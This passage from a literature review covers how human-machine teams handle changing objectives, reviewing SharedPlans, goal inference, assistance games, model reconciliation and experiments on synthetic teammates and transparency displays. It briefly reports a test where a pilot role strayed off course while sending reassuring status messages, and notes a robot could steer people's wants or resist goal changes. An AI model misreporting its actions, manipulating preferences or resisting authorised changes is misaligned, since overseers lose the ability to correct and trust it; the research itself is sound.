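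*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test which parts of the duty matter. In its simulation, three agents look after a fictional water network, and an authorised notice may tell them to deliver bottled water instead of making repairs. The simulation separately records the official objective, who has received the notice, who has acknowledged it, and which objective each agent is working on. Scripted agents that passed the notice on and adopted the new objective finished all 36 settings when they had enough time. A version that never adopted the new objective finished 12, as did a version that never passed the notice on, and this matches the number of settings in which the official objective never changed. Because the agents followed fixed scripts, the results show the effects of the rules but not how often real agents break them. They also show that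 acknowledging a change is useless by itself, since in a larger set of runs, agents that only acknowledged notices performed 89 steps of obsolete work after receiving them.

### SharedPlans

A team can be jointly committed to a goal and still get nowhere, because its members pursue it in ways that cancel each other out. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, therefore require agreement on the method as well. In their theory, called SharedPlans, a group with a collaborative plan has:

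- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of steps that together amount to the action, though the recipe may be incomplete;
- individual intentions that the group should succeed and that each partner should succeed in his or her own part;
- a plan for each step, which belongs either to one member or to a subgroup.

In the main example, a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate intends *to* cook the appetizer, which commits her to working out how. She also intends *that* Dan should manage the lasagna, which doesn't commit her to cooking it but stops her from taking the pan he needs. They have to agree on the details of the dessert, but neither needs to know the other's recipe.

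Grosz and Kraus define a group's plan in terms of its members' individual beliefs and intentions, without the special group attitude that some philosophers had proposed. Plans in their model are usually partial, and the group fills them in as it works. A plan can also become less complete, for instance when a member turns out to be unable to do an assigned step and the group has to revise its recipe for the task.

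This applies more to changes of plan than to changes of goal, since each SharedPlan is a plan for one action and a new goal needs a new plan. But the formalism gives each action a context that records which larger action it serves, and this record would still help when the goal changes. If the drone's software stored "part of the sweep" with every waypoint in its queue, the operator could cancel the sweep and find everything that depended on it. Without that record, someone has to remember which steps belonged to the old goal.

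The two theories also differ in how they account for the duty to communicate. As Tambe points out, a joint persistent goal contains the duty from the start. In SharedPlans, a member has to derive it by reasoning that the team intends to take a next step, cannot take it without knowing that the last one is over, and therefore needs to be told. This reasoning takes more computation, but it also identifies who needs the information and why.

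Both theories are specifications for designers, not programs. To meet them, a robot needs data structures for its beliefs about its teammates' goals, knowledge and condition, and processes that update those beliefs from messages and observations. These processes must handle missing updates and conflicting reports, and they need some estimate of how quickly each kind of information goes out of date.

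### Inferring a goal that may have changed

If nobody announces a change, a machine may be able to infer it. The usual method is Bayesian updating. The machine keeps a probability for each possible goal, and when it sees a person act, it multiplies each probability by how likely that action would be under that goal, then rescales them so that they add up to one:

belief in *g* after the action ∝ P(action given *g*) × belief in *g* before

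This rule assumes that the goal stays fixed. To allow for change, the machine adds a step before each update, in which it moves some probability from every goal to the others. If *s* is the chance of a switch between two goals at each step, then

belief in the new goal before the action = (1 − *s*) × old belief in it + *s* × old belief in the other goal

Suppose the drone's software considers two possible goals for the searchers, the old one of sweeping the valley and the new one of keeping contact with the woman, and gives the old goal a probability of 0.999. A searcher walks to the river bank with probability 0.6 under the new goal and 0.1 under the old one, so each such action multiplies the odds in favour of the new goal by six. The table compares a filter, or updating rule, that treats the goal as fixed with one that allows a 5% chance of a switch in either direction at each step.

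| Walks to the river bank | Belief in the new goal, fixed-goal filter | Belief in the new goal, 5% switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.978 |

The fixed-goal filter needs four actions to raise the probability of the new goal above one half, and the switching filter needs two. The fixed-goal filter also gets slower the longer the team has worked together. If an ordinary action has probability 0.9 under the old goal and 0.4 under the new one, nine ordinary actions are enough to raise the filter's probability for the old goal from 0.5 to 0.999. After eighteen, it would take nine walks to the river for the new goal to become more probable than the old one. The switching filter avoids this buildup because its 5% step always keeps the probability of the new goal at or above about 4%.

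The drawback is that the switching filter is more sensitive to slips. If one searcher walks to the bank by mistake, the fixed-goal filter's estimate moves to 0.006 and the switching filter's to 0.243. One ordinary action afterwards brings the switching filter's estimate back only to 0.141. Under the old goal, any two actions in a row have a one in a hundred chance of both being walks to the river, so this alone would give the switching filter about one false alarm over a hundred actions. A designer has to weigh late detection against false alarms when choosing *s*, and the right value depends on how often people actually change their goals, which the designer may not know.

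The calculation also treats each action as separate evidence. If six searchers walk to the river together because one of them called out, their movements are closer to one observation than six. The filter can select only from the goals on its list. If the searchers are looking for a place to cross, but the list contains only sweeping and keeping contact, each step towards the water will lead the software to assign a higher probability to a wrong goal. Experiments test how much a machine's goal inference helps a human partner.

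### Assistance games

A machine that is unsure of a person's goal also has to decide how to act in the meantime. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, of a type now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter *θ* that describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Since the robot scores well only if the human gets what she wants, it has a reason to learn *θ* and she has a reason to help it do so.

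In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. She goes first and can make two items. Then the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as a sign of a clear preference makes 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but a robot that can read the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

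Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot were not there is generally not the human's best policy. This matters because many goal-inference methods assume that a person simply takes the most efficient actions toward her goal. They also prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its present belief about *θ*. Finding the best pair of policies is still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also dropped the requirement that she act perfectly rationally. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught and the robot still learned from her teaching.

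In the original definition, *θ* is static. The human observes it once, at the start, and the proof about what the robot must remember relies on this. Suppose she makes two paperclips because *θ* is 0.8, and then an order for staples arrives and *θ* falls to 0.2. The robot correctly inferred her original goal but no longer takes her actions into account, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are now worth 18, whereas 90 staples would have been worth 72.

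The natural fix is to let *θ* change with some probability at each step of the game, and to give the robot the switching filter. The robot then gives old evidence less weight over time and has a continuing reason to watch and ask. Separating teaching from working would no longer make sense, because the human has to be able to correct the robot for as long as it acts.

When a goal can change, someone has to choose which version the robot should serve. If its reward depends on what the human currently wants, the robot can increase that reward by steering her towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Basing the reward on what she wanted at the start will make the robot resist legitimate changes. The mathematics works with either choice, so people have to decide which changes count as authorised.

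### Model reconciliation

Sometimes the machine changes its plan and people are puzzled by the change. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) addresses how a plan can be the best one in the machine's model of the task but look wasteful or wrong in the human's. Each model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs, preconditions and effects. An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model. It is complete if the corrections make the machine's plan the best one in that model too.

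They illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. To carry a block across a room safely, Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch, and tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who does not know this expects the robot to pick up the block and drive off, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. Her model differs from the robot's in three places: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a crouch, and tucking produces the crouch. The robot needs to mention only the first. Once she knows that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan is the one she would have chosen.

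Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. They contrast it with listing every difference between the models, which is easy to compute but tedious to hear. A minimally complete explanation can fail when the person learns more about the robot's model. In the Fetch example, if she later learns that moving requires a crouch, but still not that tucking produces one, the plan will look wrong to her again because it seems to leave out a step. An explanation has to be longer to hold up no matter what she learns later.

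Each model includes the goal, so telling people that the goal has changed can be a complete explanation. If the drone spots the woman and breaks off its sweep with permission, the searchers may think it has a fault. Telling them "The goal is now to keep her in view" corrects the one difference between the models that matters here.

The method changes only the human's model, and always to bring it closer to the machine's, which is the wrong direction if the machine has the outdated goal. If an operator asked the drone in the valley why it was flying away from the woman, it would answer that its goal was to cover the valley floor. That answer would be harmful if the operator took it as a correction, but very useful if they treated it as evidence of what the software had stored. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this second use, since the person can respond by negotiating a change to the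 robot's model.

The machine can instead choose a plan that people will find natural, even if it is less efficient. People then do not need an explanation, but such a plan does not always exist.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the machine already has the human's model, in the same format as its own, and that the human can plan as well as the machine can. Their evaluation measured how efficiently the algorithms found explanations for randomly generated problems, not whether people understood them. A follow-up study with people, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), still described using a model of the listener as a challenge, given people's cognitive limits and unspoken preferences. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the definition in nearly the same form. Assuming that the machine already has the human's model is a serious weakness after an objective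 changes, because the machine's record of what its partner believes is then likely to be out of date too.

### A robot that notices a change of mind

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a system for when people cannot or do not announce a new goal. In their example, rain forces a mason's crew to move indoors. The site is too noisy to talk, so when he reaches for drywall screws, his robot has to infer that he has stopped laying bricks. The water the robot has already brought is still useful, but more mortar would not be.

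In a cooking test of the system, a person and a robot take turns, and only the person knows which dish they are making. The robot has a list of possible dishes and a large but incomplete collection of action sequences that lead to each.

*Detecting the switch.* The robot keeps several candidate sets of the person's past actions that might still matter, and adds each new action to all of them. As long as at least one set fits some way of making a dish on the list, the robot assumes that the goal is unchanged. If none fits, it concludes that the person has probably switched. This method tests for consistency, whereas the switching filter shifts its belief gradually. The robot can't detect a switch between similar dishes until the person does something inconsistent with making the old dish.

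After a switch to a new dish, only some of the earlier actions are still useful. The robot discards past actions, starting with those that occur in the fewest dishes, until the remaining actions and the latest one could all belong to the same dish. It keeps up to three such sets because it cannot be sure which is right. A filter that assumes a fixed goal would keep the misleading actions along with the useful ones, while a robot that started afresh would lose them all.

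*Drawing out a revealing action.* The robot then looks a few turns ahead and prefers actions that help with many of the dishes still possible. If nine of ten possible dishes need chopped fruit and only two need oatmeal, it chops the fruit, which is likely to be useful whichever dish the person wants. Because no action can occur twice, this leaves the person with the steps that set the dishes apart, which Ghose and colleagues call differentiating actions. Their robot can therefore learn which dish the person wants sooner than one that only watches.

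The simulation used 30 recipes for six types of meal, including pasta and parfait. A simulated person could switch from any recipe to any of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs. Ghose and colleagues averaged the results over three trials. They simulated three kinds of person: one who never changed goals, one who switched once at a random point, and one who switched once and made a mistake at any step with probability 0.1. A classifier trained on 300,000 sampled sequences estimated which dish the person was making. It was right 86.8% of the time on sequences not used in training.

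The main comparison was with a method by Jain and Argall that uses a switching filter, relies mostly on recent actions, and waits for actions that reveal the goal to occur naturally. When the simulated person kept to one goal, both methods stopped making wrong guesses around the middle of the task. When the person switched goals, the new method found the new goal sooner, guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps, whether or not the person made mistakes. Two other methods, designed for fixed goals, did worse after a switch. The new method and Jain and Argall's differ in how they detect a switch, use past actions and choose actions, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

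Ghose and colleagues also ran both methods on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the human partner. In both runs, the researcher began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait at the same point and with the same action. The robot fetched yogurt and a glass, which suited the smoothie. When the researcher put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, the new method soon recognised the switch, and the robot went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit. Jain and Argall's method struggled to catch up until the last step. A guess counted as correct if the right dish was among the top three. A single run by someone who knows how the system works shows that the new method can operate on real hardware, but not how well it would work with an ordinary cook.

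The setting made inference easier than it would be in most workplaces. The person said each action aloud, so the robot had a label for every action, though not the reason for it. Neither partner could wait, every step took the same time, and both could see the complete state of the kitchen. The robot needed two to five seconds to choose an action, which is fine for taking turns but slow for work that both partners do at once. The simulated people switched to a random dish, whereas real people are more likely to switch for a reason that a partner might have noticed, such as a missing ingredient.

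The most important restriction is the predefined list of goals, which Ghose and colleagues say future work should remove. If a cook starts an unlisted dish, it will seem to the robot that she has switched, and the robot will look for the listed dish that best fits what she is doing. The list also covers only one kind of objective change, replacing one dish with another. It does not cover making both, making the salad first, or stopping because the guests have cancelled.

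A robot that only infers the goal also doesn't tell the person what it has concluded. After the switch to the parfait, the researcher had no sign that the robot had recognized the change until it fetched the oatmeal. Under joint intentions theory, the robot owed its partner notice once it had privately concluded that the smoothie had been dropped. Asking "Parfait?" would have taken a second and let the person correct a wrong guess before the robot acted on it. A language model could ask such a question in ordinary words and keep the changed requirements in an explicit list.

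## Experiments on shared understanding and team performance

The theories and formal models described so far assume that teams do better when their members have compatible ideas of the work. Psychologists began testing this on human teams in the 1990s, usually by comparing the similarity of members' mental models with the team's performance. Later experimenters included a machine, or a person pretending to be one, as a team member. Teams with more compatible understanding do tend to perform better. It is much less clear whether that advantage persists when the objective changes, because experimenters mostly kept the objective fixed.

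### Similar mental models in human teams

Lim and Klein (2006) report in *Team mental models* that theorists expect similar mental models to help when time is short and team members have little chance to talk. Teams are often in this position just after their objective changes.

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat-flight simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately judged how closely concepts about the task were related, and did the same for concepts about the team. An algorithm then measured how similar the two partners' answers were. Pairs with more similar answers on either subject later worked together better and performed better.

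In the statistical analysis, team process (what the partners did together, such as planning and coordinating) accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance. Similar knowledge seems to have helped by improving the partners' interaction, which is consistent with both sides of the argument over preparation and communication. But Mathieu and colleagues measured similarity rather than assigning it, so more capable students may have formed more accurate, and therefore more similar, models and also flown better.

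*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 studies. It uses "team cognition" to cover both similar knowledge among members and divided knowledge, where members know who knows what. After correction for measurement error, team cognition correlated with performance at .38, which means it accounts for about 14% of the variation in performance (.38 squared). The correlation varied between settings, mostly from .17 to .59.

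The correlation between team cognition and performance was .44 when people such as supervisors rated the team, and .31 when the study used an objective measure such as the number of targets destroyed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this gap, partly because raters may notice signs of shared understanding and rate the team higher because of them. The lower figure is therefore the safer guide. The same analysis found that a team's behaviour and cohesion explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

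Researchers have not settled which kind of knowledge matters more. In the 2010 analysis, knowing who knows what predicted performance better (.44) than having similar or accurate knowledge did (.32). Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the database and found that similar or accurate knowledge was the better predictor. In the flooded valley, it is therefore unclear whether the drone's operator should learn what the medic knows or only when to ask her.

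*Conditioning team cognition* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that shared understanding matters most in teams whose composition, leadership, structure or technology gives them little other support. A good display of the current goal might therefore partly make up for poor shared understanding, although the finding is about support in general, not goal displays.

### Measuring what a team shares

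In one common method, each team member rates how closely related each pair of terms is, such as "altitude" and "zoom" for a drone crew. An algorithm called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two terms only if no chain of closer links already joins them. The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links across both. If the operator's and the medic's networks have four links each and share three, there are five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. For a larger team, the researcher averages the similarity over all pairs of members.

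How researchers measure shared understanding affects what they find. In a second meta-analysis, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies with 1,511 teams. Similarity between members' mental models correlated with team process at .31 when measured with Pathfinder, but at −.05 when measured with questionnaires and rating scales. The Pathfinder result comes from only three studies with 116 teams. Similarity was also associated with better performance whichever method researchers used. Still, when a questionnaire shows no link between shared understanding and how a team works, the reason may be that questionnaires record how much of something people know or believe, but not how they organise it.

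Team members' networks can also be similar but inaccurate. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing each member's network with a reference, usually an expert's. If the operator and the medic both link the drone's battery only to the flight home, their networks match perfectly on this point. But the drone now has to stay with the woman until the boat arrives, so an expert would also link the battery to keeping contact, and both members' networks lack that link.

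A change of objective can make the expert's reference network out of date too. If the researcher drew it up for the original sweep, a team that has adjusted to the new goal will score as less accurate than one that hasn't. A network of related terms also doesn't record what the team is currently trying to do, so two people could produce identical networks for a drone search even if only one of them believes the sweep is still on.

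Researchers can measure team situation awareness by pausing a simulation to ask questions, as Endsley does, or by inferring it from what the team does. Cooke's group inserts an unexpected event and records whether the members who need to act on it do so in time. This method tests the team as a whole without interrupting the work, but it gives the same score to a team that never noticed the event and a team that noticed but responded too slowly.

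### A synthetic pilot

Cooke's group used a simulation in which three people fly a surveillance drone and photograph ground targets. A navigator plans the route and passes on limits for speed and altitude, a pilot flies the aircraft, and a photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. At each target, the work goes best if the navigator informs the pilot, the pilot and photographer then negotiate speed and altitude, and the photographer finally reports whether the picture is good.

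Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a score for the timing of these exchanges. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback, then

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose the navigator's message arrives at 0 seconds, the negotiation starts at 60 and the feedback comes at 120. The score is 120/60, or 2. If the navigator's message arrives only at 80 seconds, when the other two are already negotiating, the score is 40/60, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means the information came after the negotiation had started. Differences between scores above 1 indicate different timing, but not necessarily better teamwork.

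In the main experiment, a computer program acted as the pilot. The United States Air Force Research Laboratory had built it from about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, using ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. The program could handle misspellings but not everything people might type, so the experimenters gave the human participants templates for their messages. It predates large language models, which would probably not need the templates.

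Thirty teams took part, ten in each of three conditions. The pilot was either the synthetic pilot, an untrained participant, or an experienced member of the research staff who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Every team flew five 40-minute missions with 11 or 12 targets each. Team and pilot scores started at 1,000 and dropped with errors.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
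|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The teams with an expert pilot did best on every measure. The difference in team score between the synthetic and novice teams could easily be chance, so Cooke and colleagues concluded that the synthetic teams performed about as well as the all-human novices. That conclusion may overstate how well the synthetic teams did. In four missions the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its teammates even though they were sending well-formed messages on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, which removed some of the synthetic pilot's worst failures from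 the comparison.

Earlier tests had also made the synthetic pilot look better than it turned out to be. Over 120 trial runs with simple software partners, it averaged 889, well above the human pilots' average and high enough to suggest it would be one of the best pilots in the experiment. With people, it averaged 608, and its scores fell as the missions went on.

The unexpected events, which the researchers call roadblocks, included new targets that appeared during a mission. Teams with an expert pilot had about four times the odds of dealing with a roadblock as novice teams, and about seven times the odds as synthetic teams. The difference between synthetic and novice teams was again small enough to be due to chance.

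Communication differed in a similar way. Cooke and colleagues describe the synthetic teams as "pulling" information, by asking for it, more than they "pushed" it, by offering it before anyone asked. Their counts support only part of this. The synthetic teams sent fewer status updates and repeated more requests, but they also asked about each other's status less often than the novice teams, 5.5 times against 14.2 in the first mission. Unlike the other teams, they didn't ask fewer questions with practice. The decline in the other teams suggests that people were learning to supply information before a teammate needed it.

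In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) studied the same 30 teams to find what distinguished those that handled the new targets. They separately measured how much each team reorganised its messages, its use of the controls and the movement of the aircraft as conditions changed. The expert teams reorganised all three and adapted best. The novice teams changed how they used the controls and flew the aircraft but changed their communication less, while the synthetic teams stayed rigid throughout.

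In her 2019 talk *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cooke reported that the synthetic teams had the most predictable communication and the novice teams the least, with the expert teams in between. She calls this middle level a "sweet spot" of stability. Team members need enough consistency to rely on one another, but a team that always does the same thing can't adapt to a new target.

None of this shows that flexible communication caused the better results. The expert pilots knew both the task and the script, and their flying alone would have raised the team's score. To separate the effect of flying skill from that of communication, the experimenters would have needed a fourth condition, in which an equally skilled pilot flew without the script.

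### Breaks, failures and attacks

Cooke also describes an earlier experiment in which 39 all-human teams flew five missions, then returned for three more after a break of either 3 to 5 weeks or 10 to 13 weeks. About half the teams kept the same members, and the others returned in new combinations. Performance dropped after the break in every group except the unchanged teams with the short break. Yet observers rated teamwork higher than before in the recombined teams, but not in the unchanged ones. Tests of members' knowledge showed no change in either type of team.

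Cooke takes this as evidence for her theory that team cognition lies in interaction. She also reports that, in general, teams' performance and interaction improve with practice but their knowledge does not. A simpler explanation for some of this is that her group trains people to a set standard before the first mission, which leaves their knowledge little room to grow. The results do establish that teams can get better or worse without any change in measured knowledge, and that a questionnaire about the task would not detect this.

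A later study looked at failures of the machine. An experienced experimenter in another location played the part of a synthetic pilot and went wrong in planned ways over ten missions. Cooke gives the number of teams as 21 in one place and 22 in another. There were three kinds of trouble:

- in *automation failures*, a display stopped working;
- in *autonomy failures*, the pilot failed to understand its teammates;
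- in a *malicious attack*, the pilot flew into the wrong area while still sending the messages of a pilot on course.

Teams overcame 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures, but only 41% of teams overcame the attack. With practice, they got better at overcoming automation failures and worse at overcoming autonomy failures. Their trust in the pilot fell over the same period and was lowest in the teams that performed worst. Cooke suspects that people's attitude to the machine affects how they respond when it misunderstands them. The reverse is just as possible, since a team that repeatedly fails to make its pilot understand has good reason to trust it less.

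The attack resembles the case of the drone in the valley, whose display shows "maintain contact" while its flight controller continues the sweep. The pilot was no longer pursuing the team's goal, and its messages did not show this. To detect the change, someone had to compare its reports with the aircraft's position. The low success rate fits the idea that reassuring reports delay discovery, but it is weak evidence because the attack came only once, in the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, so the teams had never practised for it and had little time left.

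### High scores without a sense of shared understanding

In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) found that teams of people and AI agents could outscore all-human teams even though their members felt they had much less shared understanding. Sixty people, recruited online, played a game in which three partners send police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a fictional city. The study compared four types of team, with ten teams of each: three people, two people and an agent, one person and two agents, and three agents. The agents had learned the game by playing it 200,000 times and could not send or read messages.

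The teams of three agents scored highest, and the teams of three people scored lowest. The two mixed types came in between and did equally well. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in all-human teams gave their shared understanding an average of 74.8 out of 100. In both mixed types the figure was about 43. (The paper's abstract puts the mixed teams "58% below" the others. They were in fact at about 58% of the human figure, which is about 42% below it.)

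The abstract also states that perceived team cognition "was not predictive of performance". The analysis itself points to something stranger, namely that teams reporting more of it scored *lower*, significantly so for one of the three parts of the questionnaire. This is probably a result of combining different types of team. Take four invented teams:

| Team | Perceived understanding | Score |
|---|---|---|
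| All-human A | 70 | 50 |
| All-human B | 80 | 52 |
| Mixed A | 40 | 80 |
| Mixed B | 46 | 82 |

Within each type of team, the team with more perceived understanding scores higher. But a single line through all four teams slopes steeply down, because the all-human teams perceived more understanding and scored lower than the mixed teams. McNeese and colleagues recognise that their result largely reflects this difference. It therefore can't show whether people with a given set of partners perform better when they understand each other better.

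The questionnaire is another difficulty. It asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills". An agent that cannot read messages will get a low mark for listening even if it reliably sends the right truck. The answers measure how people felt about the teamwork, and were never compared with what the partners knew.

Their measure of team situation awareness overlaps too much with the game's score. Teams rate higher on it when they get the right crews to an emergency in the right order and at nearly the same time, and the score depends on the same arrivals. A team that scores well will therefore almost automatically appear aware. The agents did well on the measure, but no one tested whether they represented the situation as their partners did.

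The experiment does show that a team can do very well with little communication if the goal stays the same and the agents are already good at pursuing it. The agents always sent crews to emergencies, which was always the right thing to do. If the mayor had announced halfway through that one district should come first, people could have told each other in the chat window, but the agents would have carried on as before.

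### Believing that a teammate is a machine

Human and mixed teams could differ partly because of what people expect of a machine, regardless of what it does. Cooke and colleagues tested this before their main experiment. A human participant flew the drone from another room in each of 20 teams, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. The two groups' average scores were almost identical, at 256 and 259. People who were told the pilot was synthetic liked it more and were keener to work with it again.

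Nine out of ten of these participants later said yes when asked whether they had suspected a human, though the researchers thought the question itself had suggested the idea. If many really had realized the story was false, the experiment provides little evidence about belief in a machine.

In the same experiment, the researchers cut communication between two members for periods to measure how teams coped, but the teams mostly didn't notice. People using text chat are used to waiting for replies, so they can't tell a partner who never received a message from one who is busy. The coordinator in the valley would face the same problem if she typed her change of plan and got no reply.

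Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) got a very different result in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance*. Teams of three people in virtual reality steered a spacecraft through a series of rings on its way back to Earth. Each person controlled one aspect of its movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. In twelve others, the third member was "Alice", an expert member of the research staff whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings, even though she knew the task and the third member of the other teams did not.

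The gap appeared only when the rings were smaller. It was also absent in the first of three sessions but clear in the next two, even though the participants had by then come to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy. They spoke less than people in the all-human teams and moved their own controls more, perhaps to compensate for a partner they did not fully rely on.

Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication contributed to the poorer performance, but their data limit how much it can explain. The teams with Alice also did worse in rounds where nobody was allowed to speak, and letting people speak freely made no significant difference to either kind of team.

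The experiment also does not show that the label "AI" caused the damage, because the teams with Alice differed from the others in more than what people believed about her. The researchers had trained Alice to behave consistently, which may have made her less responsive than a novice who was working things out alongside the others. They also ran the two kinds of team in separate phases, with different people. In the drone experiment, where only the label differed, it had no effect on the score. A fair test of the label would have the same expert fly with every team, introduced as an AI to half of them and truthfully to the rest.

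### Which experiments changed the objective

Most of these experiments disturbed something other than the goal.

| Experiment | What changed | Did the team's objective change? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pilot | The kind of pilot, and new targets during a mission | Slightly, because the list of targets grew |
| Breaks and new partners | Time away and membership | No |
| Failures and attacks | The display, the pilot's understanding and its course | No, though the attacked pilot stopped pursuing it |
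| City emergencies | The mix of people and agents | No, each emergency came under the same goal |
| Spacecraft | The third partner, the size of the rings and the rules for speaking | No |

The new targets come closest to a change of objective, but they are the easiest kind of addition, since a crew can handle an extra target exactly as it handles the rest. The old targets remained valid, so nobody had to stop doing anything. The advantage of the teams with an expert pilot therefore shows that good coordination helps a team take on more of the same work, but not that these teams would have been quicker to give up a withdrawn goal.

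The meta-analyses do not fill this gap. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus sorted their studies by the kind of team, the kind of knowledge and how it was measured, but not by whether the goal changed while the team was working. Their correlation of .38 could be higher in teams whose goals change, because similar models help people adjust quickly, or lower, because people who predict each other well may keep working smoothly toward the old goal.

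A small change to the drone simulation could test this. The experimenters would train some crews to have similar mental models and leave others with different ones. Then, while the aircraft was flying to a target, they would tell only the navigator that the target no longer mattered. The pilot would have to turn, the photographer would have to discard the camera settings, and the navigator would have to find out whether both had done so. The experimenters would record how many seconds each crew member kept working towards the cancelled target, then compare the two groups to see whether similar models shorten or lengthen that time.

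## Experiments on communicating goals and detecting disagreement

When a navigator knows that a target no longer matters but the pilot does not, someone has to tell the pilot or notice that the two are pursuing different goals. Researchers have tested displays that show people a machine's goals and reasons, machines that infer a person's goal and act on it, and software that searches a team's conversation for disagreement. Several of these tools helped. But most of the experiments, like those on team performance, kept the objective fixed, so they provide only limited evidence of how the tools would work after a change.

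### What a machine should show

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what a machine should show its human partner. It has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

- At level 1, the machine shows its current state, goals, intentions and plans, so that people can perceive what it is doing.
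- At level 2, it shows its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it is taking into account, so that people can comprehend why.
- At level 3, it shows what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain its predictions are, so that people can project what comes next.

For the drone in the flooded valley, the level 1 display might read "sweeping, line 14 of 30", which would show the operator that the goal was out of date. Level 2 might add "no find entered", which would also show him how to fix it. Level 3 might add "losing sight of the river in four minutes", so he would know how long he had.

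Endsley's levels build on one another, but the levels of the display model are independent, so a designer can show predictions without reasons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review by the same research programme, illustrates why showing reasons is useful. Suppose a planning agent reports that its plan accounts for constraints *x*, *y* and *z*. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that *z* is unimportant and tell the agent to ignore it. If the agent showed only the plan, she might never realise that an unnecessary constraint was making it worse. The review also extends the model to cover information passing both ways between people and machines, because a machine can be wrong about what people are doing and need them to correct it.

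### Tests of the model

The 2018 review describes an experiment with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot on a screen. Each participant used four versions of the screen, in varying order. The simplest showed level 1 information, such as the robot's current goal, its location and its estimate of what the squad was doing. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time. The third added the robot's predictions, and the fourth also showed how uncertain the robot's information was.

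People understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its next state better and trusted it more when the screen showed predictions as well as reasons, rather than reasons alone. These effects were modest. The choice of screen accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and about 10% in trust. Workload did not differ between the screens, and marking uncertainty brought no further benefit.

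All four screens showed the current goal, so the experiment tested what reasons and predictions add when people can already see the goal. It did not test what happens when they cannot see it, which is probably the more pressing question for a team whose objective has just changed.

Other experiments tested people who had to act on a machine's advice. In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants gave orders to a group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for every mission. Each participant worked with the agent at three levels of transparency. Performance and trust rose with transparency, and the 2018 review reports that decision time and workload did not increase. It contrasts this with a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets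 using an automated classifier. Information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose.

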